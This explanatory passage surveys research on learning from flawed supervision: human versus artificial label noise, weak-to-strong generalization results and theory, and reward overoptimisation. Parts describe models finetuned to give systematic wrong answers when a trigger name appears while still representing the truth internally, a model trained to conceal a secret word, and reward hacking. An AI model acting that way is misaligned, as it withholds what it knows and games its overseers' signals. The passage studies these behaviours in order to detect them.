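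Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, compared artificial label errors with real human ones. They paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, with three workers per picture, to create CIFAR-10N. They made CIFAR-100N from CIFAR-100 in the same way, but with one worker per picture. Then they made an artificial version of each by calculating the transition matrix of the human labels and drawing random errors from it. Each artificial version therefore had the same error rate and the same confusions between classes as the human labels, but its errors fell on random pictures within each class. They trained the same network on both versions and scored it on the original test labels.

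| Training labels | Error rate | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with matched artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker per picture | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100N, one worker per picture | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

The same network scored 92.9% on CIFAR-10 after training on clean labels, so a 9% rate of human errors did nearly as much harm as a 40% rate of artificial ones. This is probably because people make mistakes on pictures that are misleading or ambiguous. To check this, Wei and colleagues divided each class of CIFAR-10 into five groups of similar pictures and found that the pattern of human errors varied between groups much more than chance would explain. They also found that networks memorised wrong labels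 more readily when the labels came from people.

The CIFAR-10N set with 40% errors exaggerates annotators' mistakes, because Wei and colleagues used the ground truth to choose a wrong label wherever an annotator had given one. But the gap also appears in the two sets with fewer errors, which they built without using the ground truth.

On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the gap of 1.2 points is about the size of the variation between training runs. In roughly half of the 100 classes, Wei and colleagues found no clear sign that the errors depended on the picture, which may be why the artificial version was a better match. CIFAR-100N also contains real cases like the cats labelled "dog", since the workers' most common label for pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong. Some of the other "errors" are open to dispute. A picture of a man holding a flatfish has the official label "flatfish", so a worker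 who chose "man" counts as mistaken.

Human errors are harder than artificial ones for standard training, but the size of the gap also depends on how the network learns. DivideMix trains two networks and treats the examples they fit easily as correctly labelled and the rest as unlabelled. It scored 92.6% on the set with 40% human errors and 93.6% on the artificial version. Another method, ELR, did slightly better with the human errors than with the artificial ones.

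More recent studies try to imitate human errors more closely. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a method that first trains a classifier on clean data. It then draws each image's error rate at random from a range around the target rate, and uses the classifier's other guesses to determine which wrong label is likely. An X-ray might therefore be labelled with a similar-looking disease. But the error rates don't depend on the images, so an ambiguous image is no more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one. This omits the feature that seems to have made the human errors in CIFAR-10N so harmful. The paper concludes that artificial noise does not fully reproduce real annotation errors, and that tests on real medical labels are more informative.

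In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) instead damage the input by blurring pictures, adding specks or lowering the contrast, then have a varied group of classifiers label the results. For example, as specks close the gaps in a handwritten 5, the classifiers start to call it an 8. The researchers know what caused each error and can make the damage stronger or weaker. On CIFAR-10, some versions of the damage produced labels closer to human uncertainty than an earlier artificial benchmark did.

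DivideMix and a related method, Co-Teaching, failed on some of these datasets in ways that they did not with similar amounts of noise from unreliable labellers. Both methods rely on networks tending to fit correct labels before wrong ones, but Cordeiro and Carneiro point out that some wrong labels are easy to fit and some correct ones are hard. A method's success on one kind of noise, even human noise, is therefore weak evidence about how it will do on another.

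### The same accuracy with different mistakes

In weak-to-strong experiments, the errors come from a small model, and the student may or may not be able to predict them. Burns and colleagues tested how much this predictability matters by creating supervisors that were equally accurate but made different mistakes.

In one experiment, they took the *activations* of a language model, the numbers that it computes internally as it reads a question, for a set of science questions. They then trained simple classifiers, called *linear probes*, to judge answers from those numbers. The weak supervisors could use only some of the numbers, while the students could use those and more. A student could therefore reproduce its supervisor's judgements exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. The researchers trained the supervisors on 10,000 examples and had them label another 13,000 for the students. They compared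 three kinds of error:

- When the labels came directly from a supervisor, the students scored hardly any better than the supervisor. They agreed with it more often than it was right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes.
- When the researchers flipped correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's, the students scored far above the accuracy of their labels.
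- When the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers, the students scored close to that supervisor's original accuracy.

In the mixed case, training removed the random errors and kept the supervisor's systematic ones. No one could have predicted that result from the labels' average accuracy, because it counts both kinds of error equally.

In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues used full finetuning on several language tasks to compare the weak supervisor's labels with five artificial sets of labels that had the same error rate. For each artificial set, they flipped the labels of a different group of examples: random examples, the longest questions, the shortest questions, the examples on which the strong model was least confident, or those on which it was most confidently correct. The student's PGR varied widely between the sets.

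The kind of error also affected the course of training. The student often kept improving throughout when the errors were random flips, but when they were the weak supervisor's own mistakes, it often improved at first and later began to copy them. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, it began copying them much sooner, presumably because a language model can easily detect length. Burns and colleagues say that it is trivial to choose errors that a student can overcome, such as random flips, but that these are very unlike the errors human supervisors make.

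In their most extreme test, they stated the weak supervisor's answer in every question, including the test questions, so a student could match its supervisor just by repeating that answer. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training. With an extra training term that rewards the student for keeping to its own confident answers, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although that method still helped on several tasks. A model trained by people would have to predict their mistakes without being told their answers, so the test gives a lower limit on PGR rather than a forecast.

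Together, the experiments indicate that students generalise better when the supervisor's errors are harder to imitate. That difficulty depends on the student as well as the supervisor, because a larger model might learn a pattern of mistakes that a smaller one could not distinguish from random errors. Burns and colleagues expect superhuman models to be very good at imitating human supervisors.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this dependence exact for a simple kind of student. The student is linear, which means that training it on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same result as mixing two separately trained students. In the main case they study, the student reproduces the part of the supervisor's error that it is able to represent and filters out the rest:

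student's error = its error after training on clean labels + the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent

Here "error" is the average squared difference from the correct value. Suppose a supervisor's error of 5 consists of one component of size 4 and another of size 1, and a student trained on clean data would have an error of 2. If the student can represent only the small component, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, but if it can represent only the large one, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's. Li and Cai construct two cases with these totals, where the supervisor's average error is 5 in both and the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The formula does not apply directly to finetuning a large language model, which is not linear in this sense, but it explains how one of two equally accurate supervisors can produce a better student.

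Some evidence also comes from language models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy, trained by a teacher with 70%, could reach 75%. Possibly they know different things, so the teacher corrects some of the student's mistakes while the student keeps some knowledge that the teacher lacks. To test this, the researchers measured how similar each teacher was to its student before training, across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite the study as evidence that the gains depend on how well teacher and student complement each other, not only on the teacher's accuracy.

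### Wrong answers from a model that can give the right ones

A student that copies its supervisor's mistakes may not know the correct answers, or it may be able to work them out but still give the answers that training rewarded. A test score cannot distinguish these cases.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models in which they knew the second explanation was true. They finetuned each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. They used eight language models and 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

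Bob's errors followed simple rules. On addition problems, he accepted an answer if it was the correct total with its first digit raised by one. He judged whether one sentence implied or contradicted another by checking whether the second sentence contained a word such as "not" or "never". He said a city was the capital of its region if it was the region's largest city.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' activations to see whether the correct answer could still be read from them when Bob's name was in the question. In the most demanding test, they trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation where people can verify easy answers but must rely on the model for hard ones.

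Each probe's score is how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on Bob's labels scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's questions scored 0.87. The best method, which compares the model's activations when it reads a question followed by each of the two possible answers, scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the researchers did not also make the questions harder, it recovered 89%.

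So the models' activations contained much of the information needed for the right answer even when the models gave Bob's wrong one. Output accuracy alone would have suggested that they had lost the ability to answer correctly. The researchers could also detect the change in behaviour without any examples of Bob's answers. They recorded the normal pattern of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions, then flagged questions whose probe outputs departed from it. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the best detectors scored about 0.95 at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

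Probes in the middle layers of the network usually tracked the truth, but probes in later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore picked the earliest layer where a probe came close to its best score on Alice's questions, which they could do without knowing the correct answers to Bob's. Methods that find a pattern in the activations mostly without labels did worse on average, and fitting them to all the questions instead of just the easy ones lowered their scores further.

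The experiment gave the probes an important advantage because the finetuning data included correct answers under Alice's name. Training therefore rewarded each model for continuing to work out the truth, and her name indicated when to use it. A student trained only on a weak supervisor's labels gets no separate set of correct answers marked by a keyword. It might retain the right answers from pretraining, or finetuning might weaken them, and the experiment on the quirky models doesn't show which.

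Later work has tried other ways to extract knowledge that a model does not state. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt. They recovered it both by examining the model's internals and by using only its outputs, so a probe is not always necessary. *Split Personality Training* (2026) replaces the external probe with a second persona, trained inside the model, that has direct access to the model's internal states.

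### How to describe the errors in a dataset

An error rate is not enough to predict what a learner will do with flawed data. A useful description of the corruption covers four properties:

| Property | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Rate | Compare the labels with the ground truth, for each class as well as overall |
| Dependence on the input | Group similar examples within each class and check whether the errors differ between groups |
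| Ease of learning | Train the student on the flawed labels and count how often it repeats the supervisor's mistakes on new examples |
| Correlation with the learner's own errors | Test the student before finetuning and count the questions that it and the supervisor both get wrong |

Researchers report the overlap between the supervisor's and the student's mistakes less often than other properties of the errors, but it can matter as much as the error rate. Suppose that a supervisor and an untrained student each get 300 out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about 90 questions, and the supervisor's labels can correct the student's other 210 or so mistakes. If they are both wrong on 250, the labels can correct only 50 of the student's mistakes and will reinforce the rest.

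Counting shared mistakes requires some correct answers. Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabelled data may not replace them. They describe two situations that look identical without the ground truth, but a student trained on a supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one and worse in the other. A limited number of clean labels can show which situation applies. Outside a simulated experiment, getting those labels means finding some questions whose answers people can check.

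## How much of its ability does a strong model show when a weaker model teaches it?

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels usually becomes more accurate than the weaker model, but it often falls well short of what it could do with correct labels. The size of the shortfall varies widely by task. In the study that began this line of research, Burns and colleagues measured this shortfall in a series of language models with the same general design and pretraining text as GPT-4. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

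### Language, chess and preference tasks

For each task, the researchers trained the weak supervisor on one part of the training data and had it label another. In the language tasks, they kept questions that shared a passage or a premise in the same part, so the supervisor did not label near copies of questions it had trained on.

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers turned every task into yes-or-no questions. For example, they split each multiple-choice question into several questions, each asking whether a particular answer was right. They balanced the yes and no answers, so guessing scores 50%. The weak labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance of "yes".

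In the chess task, a model was given the moves leading up to a puzzle and had to produce the best next move. The weak label was the small supervisor model's most likely move. The supervisor and the student each trained on 50,000 puzzles from Lichess, and the test used another 5,000. The pretraining data for all the models included chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher.

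The last task used OpenAI's private data for training ChatGPT's reward models. Given a conversation and two possible replies, a model had to predict which reply a human labeller had preferred. It scored each reply, and the difference between the scores determined the predicted probability. The ground truth is the labeller's choice, unlike in chess, where some moves are objectively better.

### What ordinary finetuning recovers

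Students scored higher than their supervisors in almost every combination of sizes, but the PGR differed widely between the tasks:

| Task | PGR after ordinary finetuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (median of 22) | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when the student is only slightly larger than its supervisor | PGR falls |
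| ChatGPT reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change |

The low figure for reward modelling matters most for alignment, because developers use reward models to train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers find better methods.

PGR also doesn't account for how well the student did before finetuning. In chess, some strong students solved fewer puzzles after finetuning on labels from much weaker supervisors than they did without finetuning.

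The researchers compared finetuning with prompting on seven of the language datasets, using correct answers for both. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many tasks as they did after finetuning. When the weak supervisor supplied the answers in the prompt instead, accuracy dropped, but the largest models still did at least as well as they did after ordinary finetuning on weak labels. The weak labels in these tasks therefore seem to work mainly by drawing out abilities the models already have.

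### Rewarding the student's own confident answers

Ordinary finetuning penalises the student for disagreeing with its supervisor, even when the student is right. Burns and colleagues reduced this problem with an *auxiliary confidence loss*, which adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's prediction, weak label) + α × CE(student's prediction, student's rounded answer)

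CE is cross-entropy. The rounded answer is 1 if the student's probability of "yes" is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and α controls how much it counts. The formula is equivalent to training the student on a single blended target:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's rounded answer

Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the supervisor gives it 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary finetuning pulls the student down towards 0.3. If α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident.

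The value of α starts at 0, so the student first learns the task from the weak labels alone. It rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The threshold also adjusts so that exactly half the examples in each batch round to "yes". This suits tasks where the two answers are equally common, and it prevents the student from rounding nearly everything to the same answer.

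The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest supervisor taught the largest student. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap. It also copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, it agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on.

The method did slightly worse than ordinary finetuning for smaller students. It also failed on some datasets, including ones where larger models did worse even when trained on correct answers. This makes sense because the second term reinforces whatever the student is confident about, including its mistakes. Setting the threshold requires knowing roughly how common each answer is, which is practical only when there are few possible answers, so the method does not carry over directly to chess moves or written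 text.

A simpler method is to discard labels that the supervisor is unsure about. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. They also tried several standard ways of limiting how far finetuning changes a model, and rewarding the model for answering rephrased questions consistently. None of these gave a significant improvement. The researchers did not tune these methods thoroughly, so some might still work.

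### Smaller steps and better preparation

In chess, students recovered much more of the gap when they were only slightly larger than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues therefore tried *bootstrapping*, in which a model teaches a slightly larger one, which then labels new examples for an even larger one. Each chain had two intermediate sizes between its smallest and largest models, with 50,000 new puzzles at every step.

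An invented example shows why this can help. Suppose a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and three larger models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If the PGR is 0.4 at every step, the first student reaches 28%, the second about 41% and the third about 56%. If the largest model trained directly on the original supervisor's labels, with a PGR of 0.1, it would reach only 26%.

Bootstrapping improved the chess results, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off with ordinary finetuning. In early tests, bootstrapping produced small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. A wide gap between supervisor and student had not lowered the PGR on those tasks, so dividing the gap into smaller steps could do little to improve it.

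For reward modelling, the researchers instead used *generative finetuning* before the student saw any weak labels. The student learned to predict the text of the conversations and replies in the ChatGPT data, with no information about which replies people preferred. This was meant to make the relevant concepts more prominent inside the model. For example, a language model trained on online reviews learns to represent whether a review is favourable, even without labels.

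This preparation raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model received it too. Most of the gap remained. The preparation may also have given the student an unfair advantage, because people or stronger models had written some of the replies. Training on a weaker model's replies would be a fairer test.

### Why doesn't the student simply copy?

Students copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. In all three kinds of task, students trained with ordinary finetuning generally agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, at least 10% of the student's answers must be copied or shared mistakes.

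Larger student models agreed with their weaker supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. This is surprising, because training rewards agreement and a larger model has more capacity to learn the mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. A correct answer may match a distinction the student already represents, so a few examples are enough to learn it. The supervisor's mistakes depend on the peculiarities of another model, so learning to predict them probably takes many more examples.

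Tests on the models' activations support this explanation. On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers trained linear probes to read the correct answers from the strong model's final layer. The probes scored 72% on average before any finetuning, compared with 82% for full finetuning on correct answers. New probes scored 78% after the model was finetuned on weak labels. Finetuning on these flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model, even where its own output was still wrong. But training the probes required correct answers, so this is not a way to train a model without them.

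Burns and colleagues compare this with earlier research on *spurious cues*, features that appear alongside the right answer in the training data but don't determine it. Finetuning on biased labels can make a model's outputs very biased while its activations still represent the intended concept well, much as in the "quirky" models described earlier.

The student can start copying its supervisor's mistakes later in training even if it never sees the same example twice. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often began to fall during its first pass through the data, so it must have been learning the general pattern of the supervisor's mistakes.

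With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student would give the supervisor's answer to every question, and its PGR would be zero. This assumes the student is flexible enough to reproduce every one of the supervisor's mistakes. If it isn't, its PGR can stay above zero however much data it trains on.

A student can also fit all its training labels without copying its supervisor on new questions. In *benign overfitting*, a model fits even the errors in its training data but still predicts well on new data. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) describes work by Wu and Sahai, who showed that benign overfitting can produce weak-to-strong generalization in a simplified statistical model. This is possible because the amount of training data is limited.

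### When can a student correct its labels?

Theorists of weak-to-strong generalization try to identify which of the supervisor's mistakes a student cannot reproduce. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) separates two effects. In *pseudolabel correction*, the student is more accurate than the supervisor on the examples the supervisor labelled. In *coverage expansion*, the student does well on examples the supervisor left unlabelled.

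Their example uses film reviews and a crude supervisor. The supervisor labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly by ignoring every other word, but it will then repeat all the rule's mistakes and have no basis for labeling the remaining reviews. A student that starts with good pretrained representations of sentences can do better, because it treats reviews with similar meanings alike.

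The theory makes this precise using *neighbours*, such as a review and its paraphrases. It needs two conditions:

- *Expansion* means that wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours.
- *Robustness* means that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer.

If both hold, the student can't copy a wrong label without also giving the wrong answer to many correctly labelled neighbours. Training penalises those disagreements, so correcting the label fits the data better than copying it. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, the bound within one class is

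student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the weak labels + supervisor's error × (1 − 1.5*c*)

The number *c* measures expansion. For any large enough group of correctly labelled examples that the student gets right, the group's neighbours must include a share of all the wrongly labelled examples that is more than *c* times the group's share of all the correctly labelled ones. The theorem also requires the supervisor to be right more than half the time and the student to fit the weak labels reasonably well.

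Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 10% of the examples and the student disagrees with 10% of the supervisor's labels. If *c* is 0.8, the student's error is at most 10% + 10% × (1 − 1.2) = 8%, which is lower than the supervisor's. If *c* is 0.5, the limit is 12.5%, so the student isn't guaranteed to improve on the supervisor.

Lang and colleagues tested the film-review example on IMDb, a public collection of reviews, with a simple classifier on top of pretrained representations. They used a language model to write paraphrases, so that they could estimate *c*. The results for the two classes were quite different:

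| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated expansion, *c* | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Rule's error on reviews it labelled | 11% | 33% |
| Upper limit on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error on the same reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on reviews the rule left unlabelled | 16% | 29% |

The student's figures are the worst of five training runs, and the upper limits come from a tighter version of the formula. The theory correctly indicated that the student would fix wrong labels on negative reviews but might not fix those on positive ones. But the test is small, with one dataset and one very simple rule. Computing the true value of *c* is also intractable, so the estimates rely on a search that could miss the worst case.

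Finetuning a model on reliable labels for easy problems does not always improve it on the hardest ones. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, trying several maximum difficulty ratings between 800 and 1300. The models improved on the test as a whole, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did no better than without finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

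### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, connect the student's improvement to its *misfit*, the amount by which it fails to match the supervisor's labels. They consider tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared distance from the right one. Under certain conditions,

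student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit, which measures how much the two disagree. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3.

The proof treats each possible set of answers to the questions as a point in space. The student can reach only some of these points, and training moves it to the reachable point closest to the supervisor. If the truth is also reachable, and the reachable region has no dents or holes, then the lines from the trained student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the squared distance from the student to the supervisor plus the squared distance from the student to the truth.

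The region is *convex*, meaning it has no dents or holes, when researchers train only a final linear layer on top of fixed representations. This does not generally hold when they finetune all of a large network. If the student can only approximate the truth, or has limited data, the bound gains extra error terms. This is consistent with the case from Li and Cai described earlier, where a student that would have made errors even after training on clean labels did worse than its supervisor.

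Charikar and colleagues found that gain and misfit matched closely in experiments on artificial and real data. This could be useful because researchers can measure misfit without knowing the correct answers. But a student can disagree with its supervisor because the student is wrong. Misfit guarantees improvement only if the student can represent the truth, and checking that normally requires some correct answers.

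The original theorem covers numerical predictions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends it to classification with cross-entropy, the usual objective for language models. It measures misfit with *KL divergence*, a standard way to calculate how much two sets of probabilities differ.

Disagreement also limits how large the improvement can be. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that

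supervisor's error − student's error ≤ *C* × √(disagreement)

where *C* is a constant and the errors and disagreement are KL divergences. If the student matches its supervisor's probabilities exactly, it can't improve at all. Training on weak labels therefore reduces the very disagreement that an improvement requires. The formula applies in the other direction as well, so a student that stays close to its supervisor can't become much worse either.

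The same paper limits how far a student's calibration error can differ from its supervisor's. *Calibration* is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%. A student that copies its supervisor closely will inherit its calibration errors, but the bound is loose for less close copies. With a disagreement of 0.1, it allows a difference of about 0.6 between the two calibration errors, on a scale from 0 to 2.

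In tests on small GPT-2 and Pythia language models, more capable supervisors produced more accurate students, as the theory suggests. However, as the supervisor became larger, the student's calibration error fell at first and then rose. The supervisor that produces the most accurate student may therefore not be the one that produces the most reliable confidence estimates.

### What pretraining contributes

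If weak labels bring out existing knowledge, they should do little for a model that has not yet acquired any. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training students from 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different stages of pretraining. The supervisors were models of about one billion parameters. The students learned to predict which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless.

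Early copies did worse than their supervisors, including roughly the first 15 for Pythia on the helpfulness data. Later copies overtook the supervisors, and eventually their accuracy levelled off and fluctuated. Students did best when a linear probe could easily read the relevant concept from the copy's activations. On one dataset, the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in Pythia students' results. It was a better guide than how well the copy predicted text, the usual measure of progress in pretraining.

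However, the design makes pretraining especially important. The researchers trained only a linear layer on top of each copy, so a student with poor representations could not improve them. Full finetuning might have helped some of the early copies. The tests also covered only preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, not mathematics or programming.

The paper also proves a result for a simplified problem in which the student must find one hidden direction in a very high-dimensional space. A student that starts in a random direction makes almost no progress, even with correct labels. Pretraining here means finding the direction along which the data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the hidden one, training on weak labels brings the student closer, until the supervisor's systematic errors stop its progress.

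This applies to hard problems with a limited number of examples. Not every learner needs pretraining to overcome bad labels. Rolnick and colleagues' digit classifiers managed without it, though their labels contained only random errors.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study what happens when training can change the student's representations. In their theory, pretraining has narrowed the search to a small group of dimensions but has not found the right direction within it. The student learns that direction from the labels of a supervisor, a small network that specialises in the task. The number of examples it needs grows roughly as *s*^1.5, where *s* is the number of dimensions in the group. If pretraining has narrowed 10,000 dimensions down to 100, the student needs on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors.

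The student also provably keeps most of what it knew about other tasks, whereas standard finetuning on correct labels can make it forget tasks closely related to the new one. This does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones, because the two procedures differ in two other ways, either of which could explain the advantage. In the weak-to-strong version, almost all the examples come from the relevant dimensions, and the method transforms the supervisor's labels before using them. The standard version uses examples that vary in every dimension and applies the labels directly. The experiments that support the theory use only artificial data.

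### When the supervisor labels unfamiliar data

In the basic design, the supervisor labels examples similar to those it learned from. People often have to judge less familiar cases, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new type of machine. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* by training supervisors on one kind of data and having them label another. The students were then trained and tested on the second kind. In the change of field described earlier, by contrast, the student's test came from a different field than its training data.

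The first experiments used ImageNet and versions of its pictures that researchers had damaged in 19 ways. On the undamaged pictures, the student clearly outperformed its supervisor. With 11 of the 19 kinds of damage, weak-to-strong generalization reversed, and the student did worse than its supervisor.

The researchers then turned to changes that occur in practice, such as pictures from new camera locations or another hospital. They compared ordinary finetuning with the confidence loss and with their own method, RAVEN, which uses several supervisors. The table gives accuracy in percent, with three supervisors for RAVEN:

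| Task | Supervisor | Ordinary finetuning | Confidence loss | RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no change | 54.9 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| Wildlife photographs, new camera locations | 43.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue images, new hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images, different period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| Product reviews, no change | 69.7 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
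| Product reviews, new reviewers | 68.2 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| Medical exam questions, from India to the US | 25.7 | 27.6 | 27.5 | 27.7 | 36.4 |

On the three image tasks with a change, ordinary finetuning had an average PGR of 0.018, compared with about 0.6 on unchanged ImageNet. The datasets differ, so the drop does not measure the effect of the change alone. But the ceilings show that the strong model could have learned all three tasks much better from correct labels.

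The text results worsened less. In the product-review rows, a Llama student with eight billion parameters and a supervisor with one billion had a PGR of 0.31 for familiar reviewers and 0.11 for new ones. For a Qwen student with seven billion parameters and a supervisor with half a billion, PGR was 0.53 and 0.30. These figures may understate the harm, because the students had more training examples in the tests with new reviewers. For preferences between replies, PGR fell only from 0.23 to 0.22 when a supervisor trained on helpfulness judged harmlessness, but the student again had more training examples in that test.

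These experiments also tested the confidence loss on newer, openly available models. For product reviews from familiar reviewers, it lowered the PGR from 0.31 to 0.17 with the Llama models and from 0.53 to 0.27 with the Qwen models. Burns and colleagues found large benefits only when the student was far larger than its supervisor, and the students here had 8 and 14 times as many parameters as their supervisors, so these results do not contradict that finding. But they do show that their jump in PGR from 0.25 to nearly 0.8 is a poor guide to how the method will work with other pairs of models. The Llama and Qwen models are also far less capable than the leading models of 2026.

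RAVEN exploits the fact that supervisors with similar scores on familiar data can differ a lot on unfamiliar data. It works in stages:

1. Train several weak supervisors from different random starting points.
2. Train the student on the examples where all the supervisors agree, giving each supervisor equal weight.
3. Train on all the examples, alternately adjusting the student and the weights so that the student's predictions match the weighted combination of labels more closely.

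The supervisor that was most accurate on the new data usually ended up with the highest weight, even though RAVEN set the weights without correct labels. On the image tasks, RAVEN with three supervisors reached an average PGR of 0.16, compared with 0.10 when the supervisors kept equal weights. On product reviews from new reviewers, it reached 0.75 with the Llama models and 0.86 with the Qwen models, though the ceilings there were only about four points above the supervisors.

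Without the second stage, the student could favour whichever supervisor happened to resemble its own early guesses. Starting with examples on which the supervisors agree gives it a better basis for comparing them. But agreement suggests accuracy only if the supervisors make different mistakes. In the main experiments they differed only in their random starting points, which Jeon and colleagues acknowledge may not capture the variety among human experts. If all the supervisors share a mistake, they will agree on it, and the student will learn it in the second stage.

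## What happens when the flawed signal is a preference or a reward?

A model that learns by imitating labels is exposed only to the errors already in its data. Many systems also train on scores for their own answers. A person or program scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model's behaviour then determines which scoring errors come up. If a bad answer happens to score well, training makes it more common, so a scoring error that was rare at first can end up affecting nearly every answer.

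Suppose a grader wrongly passes any essay that contains the word "notwithstanding", and only one bad essay in a thousand contains it. If a model is trained to imitate passed essays, the flaw adds very few bad examples to its training data. But a model that is rewarded for passing may use the word by chance, get a pass, and after enough training put it in every essay. Training on a reward therefore tends to push a model toward outputs that are wrongly rewarded.

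The scores often come from a reward model trained on *preference comparisons*, which are people's choices between two replies to the same prompt. *Reinforcement learning* then adjusts the *policy*, the model that writes the replies, to raise its scores. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods usually include a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model.

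### Optimising against an imperfect copy

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how much harm an imperfect reward does, using the gold reward model described earlier as the source of truth. They used the gold model to label the training pairs for proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy and scored the policy's replies with the gold model. They did not use these gold scores in the optimisation.

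The researchers optimised against the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy generates *n* replies and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. They call the phase in which the gold score falls *overoptimisation*.

To describe the curves, they measured how far the optimised replies had moved from the original policy's as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on the number of replies:

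KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

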